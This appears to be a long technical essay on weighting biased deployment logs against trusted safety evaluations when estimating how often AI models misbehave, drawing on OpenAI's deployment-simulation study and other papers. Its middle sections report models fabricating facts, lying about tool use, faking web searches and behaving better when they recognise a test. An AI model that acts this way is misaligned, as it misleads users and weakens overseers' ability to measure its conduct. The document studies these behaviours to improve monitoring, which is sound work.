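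One reason is that 400 runs contain so few harms that a forecast of 0.2% does almost as well as one of 0.1%. The other is the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a harm to the data, more than the 0.4 that the trusted runs will contain on average. Giving the log a large weight makes that half-harm negligible. Reznik notes that the prior distorts only the first few predictions, but when a harm occurs once in a thousand runs, the distortion lasts for roughly the first thousand. If the calculation leaves out the half-harm, the formula's η does slightly better than full weight when the log's harm rate is double the true rate, at 0.10 nats against 0.12.

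None of this justifies counting the log in full. The bias barely changes the log-loss over 400 runs, but at full weight the interval is 0.17% to 0.23%, which excludes the true rate. A developer who has to report both a best guess and an interval should use the smaller η.

The squared-error formula suits such a small evaluation better because its derivation holds for any number of trusted runs. It also has some support from log-loss. Reznik shows that, to a close approximation when the gap is small, the same η is best for predicting each trusted run, however many came before it. For a yes-or-no harm, the equation for that η is exactly the squared-error formula, 1/E = 1/N₀ + b²/σ². For the log whose harm rate is twice the true rate, this means borrowing about 990 runs instead of 1,280.

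### Nobody knows the bias

Both formulas need the size of the bias, which the developer doesn't have. Reznik's compression paper tries three ways around this, and each has a counterpart for deployment logs:

- **Use the spread among earlier data sets.** Texts that differ a lot from one another will probably also differ from the next one. This cut the excess length by 19.9%, but for one book the best weight was four times the one that the spread suggested. A developer would need several earlier products with both a log and a good evaluation.
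- **Estimate the gap as the new data arrive.** This cut the excess by 18.1%. It needs enough new data to reveal the gap.
- **Average over many weights.** The program runs a grid of weights at once and shifts towards those that predict well. This gave the 22.7% cut, almost as good as choosing the best weight in hindsight. For a log of 100,000 records, the grid would have 19 weights, and the guarantee allows an extra cost of up to ln 19, or 2.9 nats. That is nearly the whole cost of ignoring the log when there are 400 runs, so the guarantee is of little use here, even if the method does better in practice.

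Reznik also points out that detecting a divergence of D takes roughly d/(2D) observations, which is the same number as the cap. It would therefore take something like 1,300 trusted runs to detect that the log's harm rate is double the true rate. If the log is worth more than the trusted runs, there are probably too few trusted runs to reveal how biased it is. The bias is easier to detect when the log's rate is ten times the true rate, but such a log is worth only 36 runs.

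Galwey (2016) concludes in *Supplementation of a clinical trial by historical control data* that medical trials may gain little or nothing from choosing the discount by comparing old and new data. Wang and Tiwari note that their rule no longer minimises the error once estimates replace the true bias and variances, and they advise capping the borrowing.

Galwey advises comparing the results under a range of assumptions, and the formula makes that easy. Suppose the developer thinks the log is equally likely to be too high by a factor of 1.5 or 3. Averaging the two squared biases gives a borrowed size of about 470. This is much closer to the worse case's 250 than the better case's 3,840, because the larger bias contributes most of the average once squared. A developer who considers bias more harmful than chance error can also multiply b by a chosen factor, as Wang and Tiwari do. Doubling b would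 cut the borrowed size to about 120. These choices need evidence about how far logs and evaluations have differed before, and some of those gaps have now been measured for AI systems.

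## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour and the measured gap between tests and logs

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tests a way of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. The paper gives rates of the same kinds of misbehaviour from safety tests, an old model's log and real use of the new model. These figures also show how far each source was from the rate it might have stood in for, and a developer needs to know that difference before choosing η.

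### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A deployment log mixes users' questions with the old model's answers. Deployment simulation keeps the questions and replaces the answers:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of things to track.
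4. Have another language model, the grader, mark each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

This removes one source of bias before anyone chooses a discount, as adjusting the survey data did in the job-training study. The old model's final answers no longer matter, but the new model's users may still be different people or ask different things. The method also simulates only a single reply, though simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

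Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

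OpenAI's researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but registered those for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

To compare forecasts, they used the log-loss of a binomial count. If the graders mark K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p,

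loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N.

On average, the true rate has the lowest loss. The semaglutide study scored its predictions in much the same way, but on a small trial instead of a large set of real conversations.

### How close the forecasts came

Over three releases and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation was easier to achieve because the rates ranged widely, from a few per 100,000 replies to several hundred. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent bias, since forecasts that were always three times too low would have a correlation of 1. The size of the errors is a more useful measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times in either direction and states that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger.

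The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what people asked. Most of the large errors remained. They suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and have since changed it. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

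Conversations are hardest to copy faithfully when the model uses tools, because a web page or a folder of code may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model made up the tools' responses, and a judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. OpenAI still uses the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on simulated coding work. In more than 54,000 such tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour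 as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Test failure rates hundreds of times too high

OpenAI's standard safety tests use "challenging prompts", real messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the tests for violent content but produced such content in 0.014% of real replies, a ratio of about 1,200. For sexual content, the ratio was about 60. The model failed none of the tests for help with non-violent crime, but graders found such help in 0.0114% of real replies.

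OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.2 documentation that these error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", and the tests are meant to find weaknesses, not estimate rates. But the tests are small, controlled and carefully built, so a developer could easily mistake them for the trusted data in a power prior. The error rate in an accurate log would then look hundreds of times too low, and any rule that weights the log by its agreement with the tests would discard it.

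Williams and colleagues tried to make the tests comparable with real use. For each category, they fitted a line relating test scores to real rates across three earlier models, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. Seven of the nine resulting forecasts were within a factor of about two of the real rate. The other two, for extremism and non-violent crime, were too low by more than a factor of ten.

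The tests can also predict whether a harm will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every test, so the scores predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7, a difference of only two cases in a small sample.

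### Assuming that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They calculated GPT-5.2's rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean from a Jeffreys prior and the whole log. This baseline is a power prior with η = 1 and no trusted runs.

Simulation did not beat the old log. It had lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether simulation was better). The blinded analysis had given p = 0.20, also far from significant. Williams and colleagues then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. The correct figure is much closer to GPT-5.4's rate of 322, so the correction improved the old log's result.

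A single entry could matter that much because log-loss gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and better by a similar margin on lying about tools. The other 17 categories hardly affected the total.

In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. OpenAI stresses this result because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But selecting these categories puts the old rate at a disadvantage, since it is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. Simulation was closer in only 3 of the other 9 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories will change this much.

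The study doesn't combine the two sources, but the published rates allow a rough check of how that would have done. Summed over the 20 categories, the extra log-loss compared with knowing the real rates was about 0.0023 nats per reply for simulation and 0.0017 for the old rate. A plain average of the two forecasts would have reduced it to 0.0012, because the two forecasts were wrong about different harms. This is one release, examined after the fact, but it is some evidence that a developer gains by giving each source partial weight.

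### Why one η doesn't suit every harm

Now that the real rates are known, the squared-error formula gives the η that would have been best for each source. The table assumes 100,000 records from each source and shows rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's log | Simulated GPT-5.4 | Real GPT-5.4 | Best η for the old log | Best η for the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
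| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The best η for the old log varies by a factor of about 50 across types of misbehaviour, even though the same company drew the conversations from the same product and used the same grading model. The old log should have had more weight than the simulation for harassment, but far less for lying about tools. A single η of 0.1 would have been about right for fabricated facts in the old log, but would have given its figure for lying about tools ten times too much weight.

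The smallest gaps may be partly due to chance, so the largest values of η are uncertain. The formula also penalises sources only lightly when their rates are too low. Because a rate can't fall below zero, even a forecast of no calculator hacking would have been wrong by only 100% of the true rate. A developer who worries more about missing a harm than overestimating it should use a smaller η than the table gives for that row.

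These gaps can also provide a starting value for a harm with no history of its own. If we exclude replies in which the model mentions being tested, which are not a harm, and average the squared proportional errors over the other 19 categories, the old log was worth about as much as a trusted evaluation large enough to find three harms, and the simulation about as much as one large enough to find five. Finding three harms takes about 3,000 trusted runs if the harm occurs in 0.1% of replies, but about 600 if it occurs in 0.5%, so two harms with the same proportional error need different values of η if one is more common. These are averages over all ChatGPT users in the sample, and the gap for a small group such as the Welsh speakers could be larger.

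The age of the logs also matters. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions after release. The researchers had drawn old conversations from a long period, and now think that the most recent ones might have worked better.

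### Volunteered public chats

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to share their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 of these chats, had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each, and compared the graded results with real use.

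For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates predicted from public chats were within roughly a factor of three of the real ones on average. There were good reasons to expect such predictions to fail. Volunteers may avoid sensitive subjects in chats they have agreed to publish, and people now use chatbots for different things. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. When Williams and colleagues directly compared predictions from WildChat with predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for the ChatGPT conversations.

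These small differences greatly change how much weight a source deserves. For a one-in-a-thousand harm, a log is worth 3,840 trusted runs if its rate is 1.5 times the true rate, but only 250 if its rate is three times the true rate.

Six categories depend on the model using tools or carrying out tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The six make up most of the misalignment categories, where the average error was only 3.6 times, and 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Most likely, a few enormous misses dominate the figure of 37, so it doesn't describe a typical error. It is still a reason to give WildChat almost no weight for such tasks, because nobody can tell beforehand which predictions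 will be badly wrong, and a log that is ten times too high for a one-in-a-thousand harm is only as informative as 12 trusted runs.

A developer who used one η for everything in WildChat would have to either waste useful information about ordinary conversation or accept almost worthless information about tools. Setting η separately for each harm avoids this. If there are too few past comparisons to do that, the developer could at least use one η for harms in conversation and another for harms that involve tools.

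### People and conversations missing from the log

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and traffic from business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, software that calls the model directly, and the coding product Codex. For technical reasons, they also left out every conversation with an attached file. They say their rates best describe the remaining traffic.

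OpenAI applied the same filters to the real conversations it used to check the forecasts. The median error of 1.5 times therefore covers only the gap between a forecast and the filtered traffic, and leaves out any difference between that traffic and the conversations the filters removed. That difference could be large. In the medicines example, excluding conversations with attachments would remove those in which people upload a prescription. The filters could also miss people asking about an overdose, who have an obvious reason to use a temporary chat.

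The bias from exclusions is easy to write down:

bias = share excluded × (rate among those included − rate among those excluded).

Suppose the log leaves out 40% of the Welsh speakers' conversations, and a harm occurs in 0.1% of the recorded conversations and 0.2% of the missing ones. The true rate is 0.14%, so the log's rate is too low by 0.04 percentage points. Even with perfect labels and unlimited records, the log would estimate the true rate only about as accurately as 8,700 trusted runs.

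The developer usually knows what share of conversations the log excludes, but not how often those conversations are harmful. For a rare harm, the share alone doesn't usefully limit the true rate. If the log leaves out just 1% of conversations and all of them are harmful, a recorded rate of 0.1% would hide a true rate of about 1.1%. That case is absurd, but only outside knowledge can rule it out. The most direct remedy is to run trusted evaluations on the kinds of conversations the log excludes, for example by writing test conversations with uploaded prescriptions. A few dozen of these could reveal a very high rate among the missing users, but not a moderately raised one.

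### Grader error

A grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, true positives make up 0.09% of records and false positives 0.10%, so the reported rate is 0.19%. The grader makes very few mistakes by ordinary standards, but the reported rate is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false. A log of 100,000 records labelled this way estimates the true rate about as accurately as 1,200 trusted runs.

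The developer can in principle solve the equation for the true rate, but an accurate answer requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. If the specificity were really 99.85%, the measured rate would be 0.24%, and a developer who assumed 99.9% would wrongly calculate a true rate of 0.16%. Experts would have to read about 100,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points.

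Having experts read only the flagged conversations takes far less of their time. In this example the grader flags about 190, and experts would confirm 90 of them. The estimated rate would then be 0.09%, too low only because the grader missed a tenth of the real cases, and the same log would be worth about 50,000 trusted runs instead of 1,200. The developer would still need some evidence that the grader misses few cases. A random sample of a thousand unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain none of the ten missed harms, so a better check is to test the grader on cases that experts already know to be harmful.

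OpenAI's graders must have much higher specificity than this for some categories. They marked only 3.7 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 for self-harm, so they can't have wrongly marked more than about 4 in 100,000. Most of the marked replies could still have been harmless. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they applied the same graders to the simulated and the real replies. If the graders made the same error on both, the forecasts would look accurate even though both rates were wrong.

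Errors that change from one model to the next are harder to deal with. For most forms of dishonesty, the grader relies on the new model's written reasoning, where the model may admit that it is unsure of something it presents as certain. If a later model reasons less openly, the grader will catch fewer cases, and dishonesty will appear to have fallen when it has not. Sheahan and Carroll measured how much the reasoning matters by hiding it from the grader. The average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled.

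### When the trusted evaluation is the biased source

Choosing η by agreement with the trusted data assumes that the trusted rate is accurate apart from random error. This assumption fails if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". OpenAI reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

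Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others will check or score its work.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
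|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't want, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The near-perfect classification is weak evidence about behaviour by itself, because the copy was told to look for tests and mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The 26.8% figure also comes largely from one of the fifteen scheming tests, in which the model mentioned being tested 44% of the time. It never did so in eight of the others. The results on metagaming are stronger evidence of a problem. A monitoring model rated the influence of metagaming on decisions at 51 and 73 out of 100 on average in the two groups of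 tests, and at less than 0.1 in real use.

According to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation group Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think its tests provided much evidence.

In the Welsh example, false alarms are one possible reason why the log's rate of 0.9% was higher than the trusted rate of 0.5%. Another possibility is that the log is accurate and the model was more careful when a question looked like an exam. If so, the trusted results are about 1.5 times as probable under the wrong rate of 0.5% as under the right one of 0.9%. If the developer ran 8,000 tests and found 40 harms, the results would favour the wrong rate by about 5,000 to 1. A rule based on fit would then push η for the accurate log towards zero, and more testing would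 make the mistake worse.

Yang and colleagues' error guarantee, Lin and colleagues' ELPD rule and the test-then-pool method all have this weakness, because none of them can show which source is wrong when the sources disagree. To find out, the developer has to vary the signs that the model is being tested while holding everything else fixed. For example, pharmacists could grade answers to the same dosing questions in two forms, one written like an exam and one placed inside a real conversation. A difference in harm rates would measure the effect of the format directly, but at these rates, detecting it would take thousands of runs of each form.

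Deployment simulation suggests a better way to build the trusted evaluation. The developer could draw 400 openings from the Welsh speakers' real conversations, have the current model reply, and ask pharmacists to grade the answers. The conversations would contain few signs of a test, and expert labels would remove most of the grader error. The model could still detect the test without mentioning it, which is hard to rule out because two of the three measures depend on what it writes in its reasoning. The openings would also come from the same filtered log, so anyone missing from the log would be missing from the evaluation too. The two sources could then agree closely while both were wrong about the whole group.

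Replaying conversations helps when comparing two models. If both answer the same conversation openings, a difference in their harm rates can't come from differences between their users. In ordinary logs, it could if users chose the model themselves.

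## Language-model logs in which users chose the model

People who can choose between language models use different ones for different work. Anthropic (2026) found that paying users of its Claude app chose Opus, its most capable class of models, for 55% of computing tasks but 45% of educational ones. If computing tasks lead to more harmful answers than educational ones, Opus will have a higher harm rate in the log than an equally safe model that is used more for education. The developer can remove this bias fairly easily by comparing the models on similar tasks, since the log records what people asked.

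Differences between users are harder to remove. In the same data, the success rate of conversations was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had joined at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap was still about 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model, the country and other recorded factors. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions, or people who got poor answers may have left. A log records an account's age, but not the user's skill, patience or taste. If one of these unrecorded traits affects both which model a person picks and how well the conversation goes, it is a hidden confounder.

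The last users of OpenAI's GPT-4o are an extreme example. OpenAI had restored access to the older model after some subscribers said they preferred its warmth, but by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, some of whom had formed emotional bonds with the model. Their conversations would be a good guide to how often GPT-4o encourages dependence in the people still using it, but a poor guide to how often it would do so in an average person. Whether the log is biased therefore depends on which users the developer wants to know about.

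### An unrecorded taste for short answers

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study hidden confounding in user ratings. In their example, a user who likes short prose picks a terse model and rates it highly. The log records the prompt, model, reply and rating, but not this preference.

The model affects the reply, which affects the rating. The user's taste affects both the choice of model and the rating. The developer wants to know only how each model affects ratings through its replies, but average ratings in the log also reflect the tastes of the users who picked each model.

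The mixture can even put the wrong model ahead. Suppose 30% of readers like short prose. They approve of 90% of short replies and 40% of long ones, while everyone else approves of 40% of short replies and 70% of long ones. If readers were assigned models at random, a terse model would have an approval rate of 55% and a wordy one 61%. But if 90% of the readers who like short prose pick the terse model, and only 10% of the others do, the approval rates in the log will be 80% for the terse model and 69% for the wordy one.

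Comparing ratings of identical replies wouldn't correct the ranking, because most readers of short replies in this log like short replies.

### What an experiment and replay can recover

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data:

- **The log** is large, but users chose the model.
- **The experiment** is small. The developer assigns models at random and collects ratings.
- **Replay** runs each model on stored prompts. It produces as many replies as the developer can afford, but no ratings.

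They prove that the experiment and replay are enough to find each model's value, meaning the average rating it would get if everyone used it. For a given prompt,

value of a model = sum over possible replies of (chance that the model gives the reply) × (average rating of that reply in the experiment).

The ratings come from the experiment, and the chance of each reply comes from replay. Because users are assigned to models at random, the people who read a short reply have the usual mix of tastes, and their average rating is fair. In the example above, the fair approval rate is 55% for short replies and 61% for long ones. If replay shows that a new model answers briefly 40% of the time, its value is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 61%, or 58.6%. The new model need not have been in the experiment, but its replies must resemble some that were. Averaging over prompts gives the model's overall value.

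Two long replies are almost never identical, so the developer has to predict ratings from features of the text. A few hundred experimental ratings may be too few to do this well. Although the log doesn't appear in the formula, it can reduce the prediction error. It can't correct for a badly run experiment or an unrealistic replay.

Many harms are simpler to assess than ratings because the reader's taste doesn't affect the judgement. If pharmacists judge whether a dose is dangerous, replay and the pharmacists' grades are enough without a randomised experiment. An experiment is necessary when the outcome depends on something about the user that the transcript doesn't show. For example, a dose that is safe for most adults may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease who didn't mention it.

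### Five assumptions, and why long conversations break them

The theorem covers a single reply to a stored prompt, and Jin and Syrgkanis leave longer interactions to future work.

| Assumption | For a single reply | For a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone decides which model each person in the experiment gets | Holds by design | Holds if each person keeps the same model throughout |
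| Replay produces the replies that the live model would have given | Holds if settings, tools and context match | Fails, because replay can't produce the user's new messages |
| The same person would rate the same reply the same way in the log, the experiment and later use | Fails if standards change | Fails if standards change |
| Once the prompt and the model are fixed, the reply doesn't depend on the user's hidden traits | Fails if the model uses memories that the log omits | Fails, because the transcript includes what the user writes next |
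| The experiment's prompts match those in the target | Depends on who takes part | Fails after the first turn if different models lead to different follow-up questions |

Rating standards change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of English-language votes calling both replies bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. At that pace, the share would be about 9 points lower in votes cast six months before an experiment than in votes cast during it, even with no confounding. The standards of pharmacists working from a written definition of harm should drift less.

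Stored memories about users are a newer problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the same model answered questions with and without stored information about the user, and users sometimes strongly preferred the answer that didn't use it. If the log keeps the prompt but not the memories, two people with the same recorded prompt may get different replies because of who they are. The developer can fix this by storing the memories with the prompt and replaying both.

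No method this simple works for later turns. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations with the user's original messages and acknowledges that this leaves out how the user would have adapted to different replies. To measure the effect, *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user whose requirements change during the conversation. It took cases where one model passed a test and another failed, then gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. The failing model then passed 45.8% of the time. When the passing model was given the user messages from the failed conversation, it failed 54.2% of the time. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of results.

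They also tried copying the whole earlier conversation, including the other model's replies, so that the tested model wrote only the final answer. About 60% of results then switched to match the other model's. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which also keeps the old model's earlier replies, could therefore make a new model look more like the old one than it is.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary traffic, because the scenarios are a stress test in which earlier turns matter a lot and the swaps cover only cases where the two models had disagreed. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% in live simulated conversations, so many of the errors may cancel out in an average. But the errors would not cancel if every old conversation came from a model safer than the new one.

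One solution is to estimate only the value of individual turns. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this with coaching logs and makes no claim about whole conversations. Another is to use live replies instead of replay. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design where two models answer each question and the user sees and rates one of the answers, picked at random. This doubles the number of replies to generate, but both models answer from exactly the same context. To learn about harm over a whole conversation, the developer can randomly assign each person one model from start to finish and measure the outcome directly.

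### Six methods on 48 news articles

The theorem doesn't establish the best way to use the log, so Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods. They took 48 difficult news articles, each summarised by 20 systems, and had a language model score every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They then invented four types of reader who value these qualities differently. In the simulated logs, a reader's type influenced which system the reader used, while in the simulated experiments systems were assigned at random.

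The aim was to recommend the best system for each new article. Regret is how far the recommended system's summary falls short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and Syrgkanis ran the comparison in 48 settings, with 30 random seeds each. The settings combined six strengths of hidden influence, two log sizes, two experiment sizes and two ways of turning scores into ratings.

| Method | How it uses the data | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
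|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits both sources together, with a weight chosen by predicting held-out experimental data | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log alone | Fits only the log's ratings | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment alone | Fits only the experiment's ratings | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | Fits the log, then uses the experiment to estimate and subtract its bias | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Residual CVCI | Subtracts the log's predictions from the ratings, then pools what remains | 4.40 | 24.0% |
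| Learned representation | Uses the log to learn a short description of each reply, then fits only the experiment's ratings | 5.62 | 77.6% |

CVCI, the method from the job-training study, did best overall. Its advantage over the experiment alone depended on the number of experimental labels. With the simpler of the two ratings, the average regret was:

| Log records | Experimental labels | CVCI | Log alone | Experiment alone |
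|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0120 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0120 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 |

With 20 labels, about one per system, CVCI had 25% lower regret than the experiment alone when it used the smaller log, and 14% lower when it used the larger one. With 200 labels, the experiment alone was slightly better in both cases.

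CVCI itself gained nothing from the extra labels. Its results are nearly the same as those from the log alone, which suggests that it gave the log almost all the weight. That weighting worked well here, perhaps because a recommendation only has to put the right system first, and a bias that raises every system's rating equally doesn't change which one is rated highest.

The size of the gain with 20 labels is uncertain. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so its regret shouldn't depend on the log's size, yet it was 0.0170 in one case and 0.0140 in the other. The 0.0030 difference is presumably noise, and CVCI's largest advantage was only 0.0042. On artificial ratings, the experiment-only method performed best in none of 12 settings with 20 labels and 5 of 12 with 100, which fits the main result. In a separate run on the real summaries the pattern reversed, and the experiment-only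 method performed best in 4 of 12 settings with 20 labels and none with 100.

Estimating each system's average rating is closer to estimating a harm rate, and for this task the log remained useful for longer as experimental labels were added. With 20,000 log records, the typical error was 0.048 for both the log alone and CVCI. The experiment alone had an error of 0.109 with 100 labels, 0.081 with 200 and 0.060 with 800, though part of this may come from the difficulty of predicting ratings from text. The learned representation had the smallest error, about 0.02, even though it came last at recommending systems. A developer therefore can't assume that the method that best ranks models will also best estimate their levels. An error of 0.048 is nearly ten times as large as a harm rate of 0.5%.

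### When the definition of a good answer changes

In the second version of the ratings, each type of reader cared mainly about one quality, and a summary scored well only if it passed a high threshold. Using the experiment alone gave a lower average regret than CVCI (0.0376 against 0.0423), whereas CVCI had the lower regret with the simpler, smooth ratings (0.0126 against 0.0147). A yes-or-no harm is more like the threshold version, so adding the log may not help as it did with the smooth ratings.

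A second benchmark used software bugs and one proposed fix from each of several coding agents. Jin and Syrgkanis kept 2,000 log records and 100 experimental labels and varied how much the rating depended on whether the fix worked. The rest of the rating depended on the change's size, how localised it was and how closely it stuck to the reported problem.

When these other qualities determined the whole rating, the learned representation did best, beating the better of CVCI and the log alone by 0.0039. The methods were level when working fixes had a weight of 0.25, and at the highest weight the learned representation was worse by 0.0415. The method had learned from the log to describe a fix by features such as its size. Those features explained 35% of the variation in the rating at one extreme and 8% at the other. Most of the other changes in ranking were too small to matter, since the two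 best methods were within 0.0015 of each other in 20 of the 25 versions of the rating.

For the medicines assistant, a log might record the length of each answer, whether the user rephrased the question and whether the user complained. These records could help predict which answers people find unhelpful without helping much to identify dangerous doses. A developer who changes the definition of harm therefore has to check again whether the log helps.

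### Confounding that the researchers built in

Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the logs and experiments in these benchmarks by drawing both from the same stored pool of scored outputs, which were real summaries and bug fixes. They also wrote the rule by which a reader's type influenced the choice of system, so the logs and experiments differed only in how readers came to use each system. A real log may also contain older prompts, come from different users and reflect changing standards.

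The logs also held less information than their size suggests. Each run's training set contained about 38 articles, or roughly 770 summaries, so a log of 20,000 records would include each summary about 26 times on average, whereas real users keep asking new questions. This repetition may be why making the log ten times larger hardly reduced regret. Each test used only about ten articles, which made the results noisier.

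Jin and Syrgkanis suggest pairing real logs with randomised trials as future work, and some suitable data already exist. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. The pair was picked at random in 72% of the votes and by the user in 19%. Researchers could treat the random votes as the experiment and the others as the log, then test how well a few random votes, pooled with the log, predict the remaining random votes.

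This test would still be imperfect because users also decide whether to pick their own models, so the two groups of voters may differ. *compar:IA* (2026) adds that the site attracts people already interested in AI, who may write short prompts to test the models. So even if the random votes are free of confounding, they may be a poor guide to everyday use. They also come only from people who chose to vote, which is a separate source of bias.

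### When a log stops helping with a harm rate

The summarisation results suggest that a log is most useful when trusted labels are very scarce. For a rare harm, the log should remain useful even with more trusted labels. Every rated summary carries some information about quality, whereas at a harm rate of 0.5%, 200 test conversations contain only one harm on average.

The squared-error formula gives a rough idea of how long. If the true rate among the Welsh-speaking users is 0.5% and the log's rate is 0.9%, the log is worth about 310 trusted runs, however many the developer already has. At the right weight, it lowers the mean squared error by 44% when added to 400 trusted runs, but by only 7% when added to 4,000, which would contain about 20 harms.

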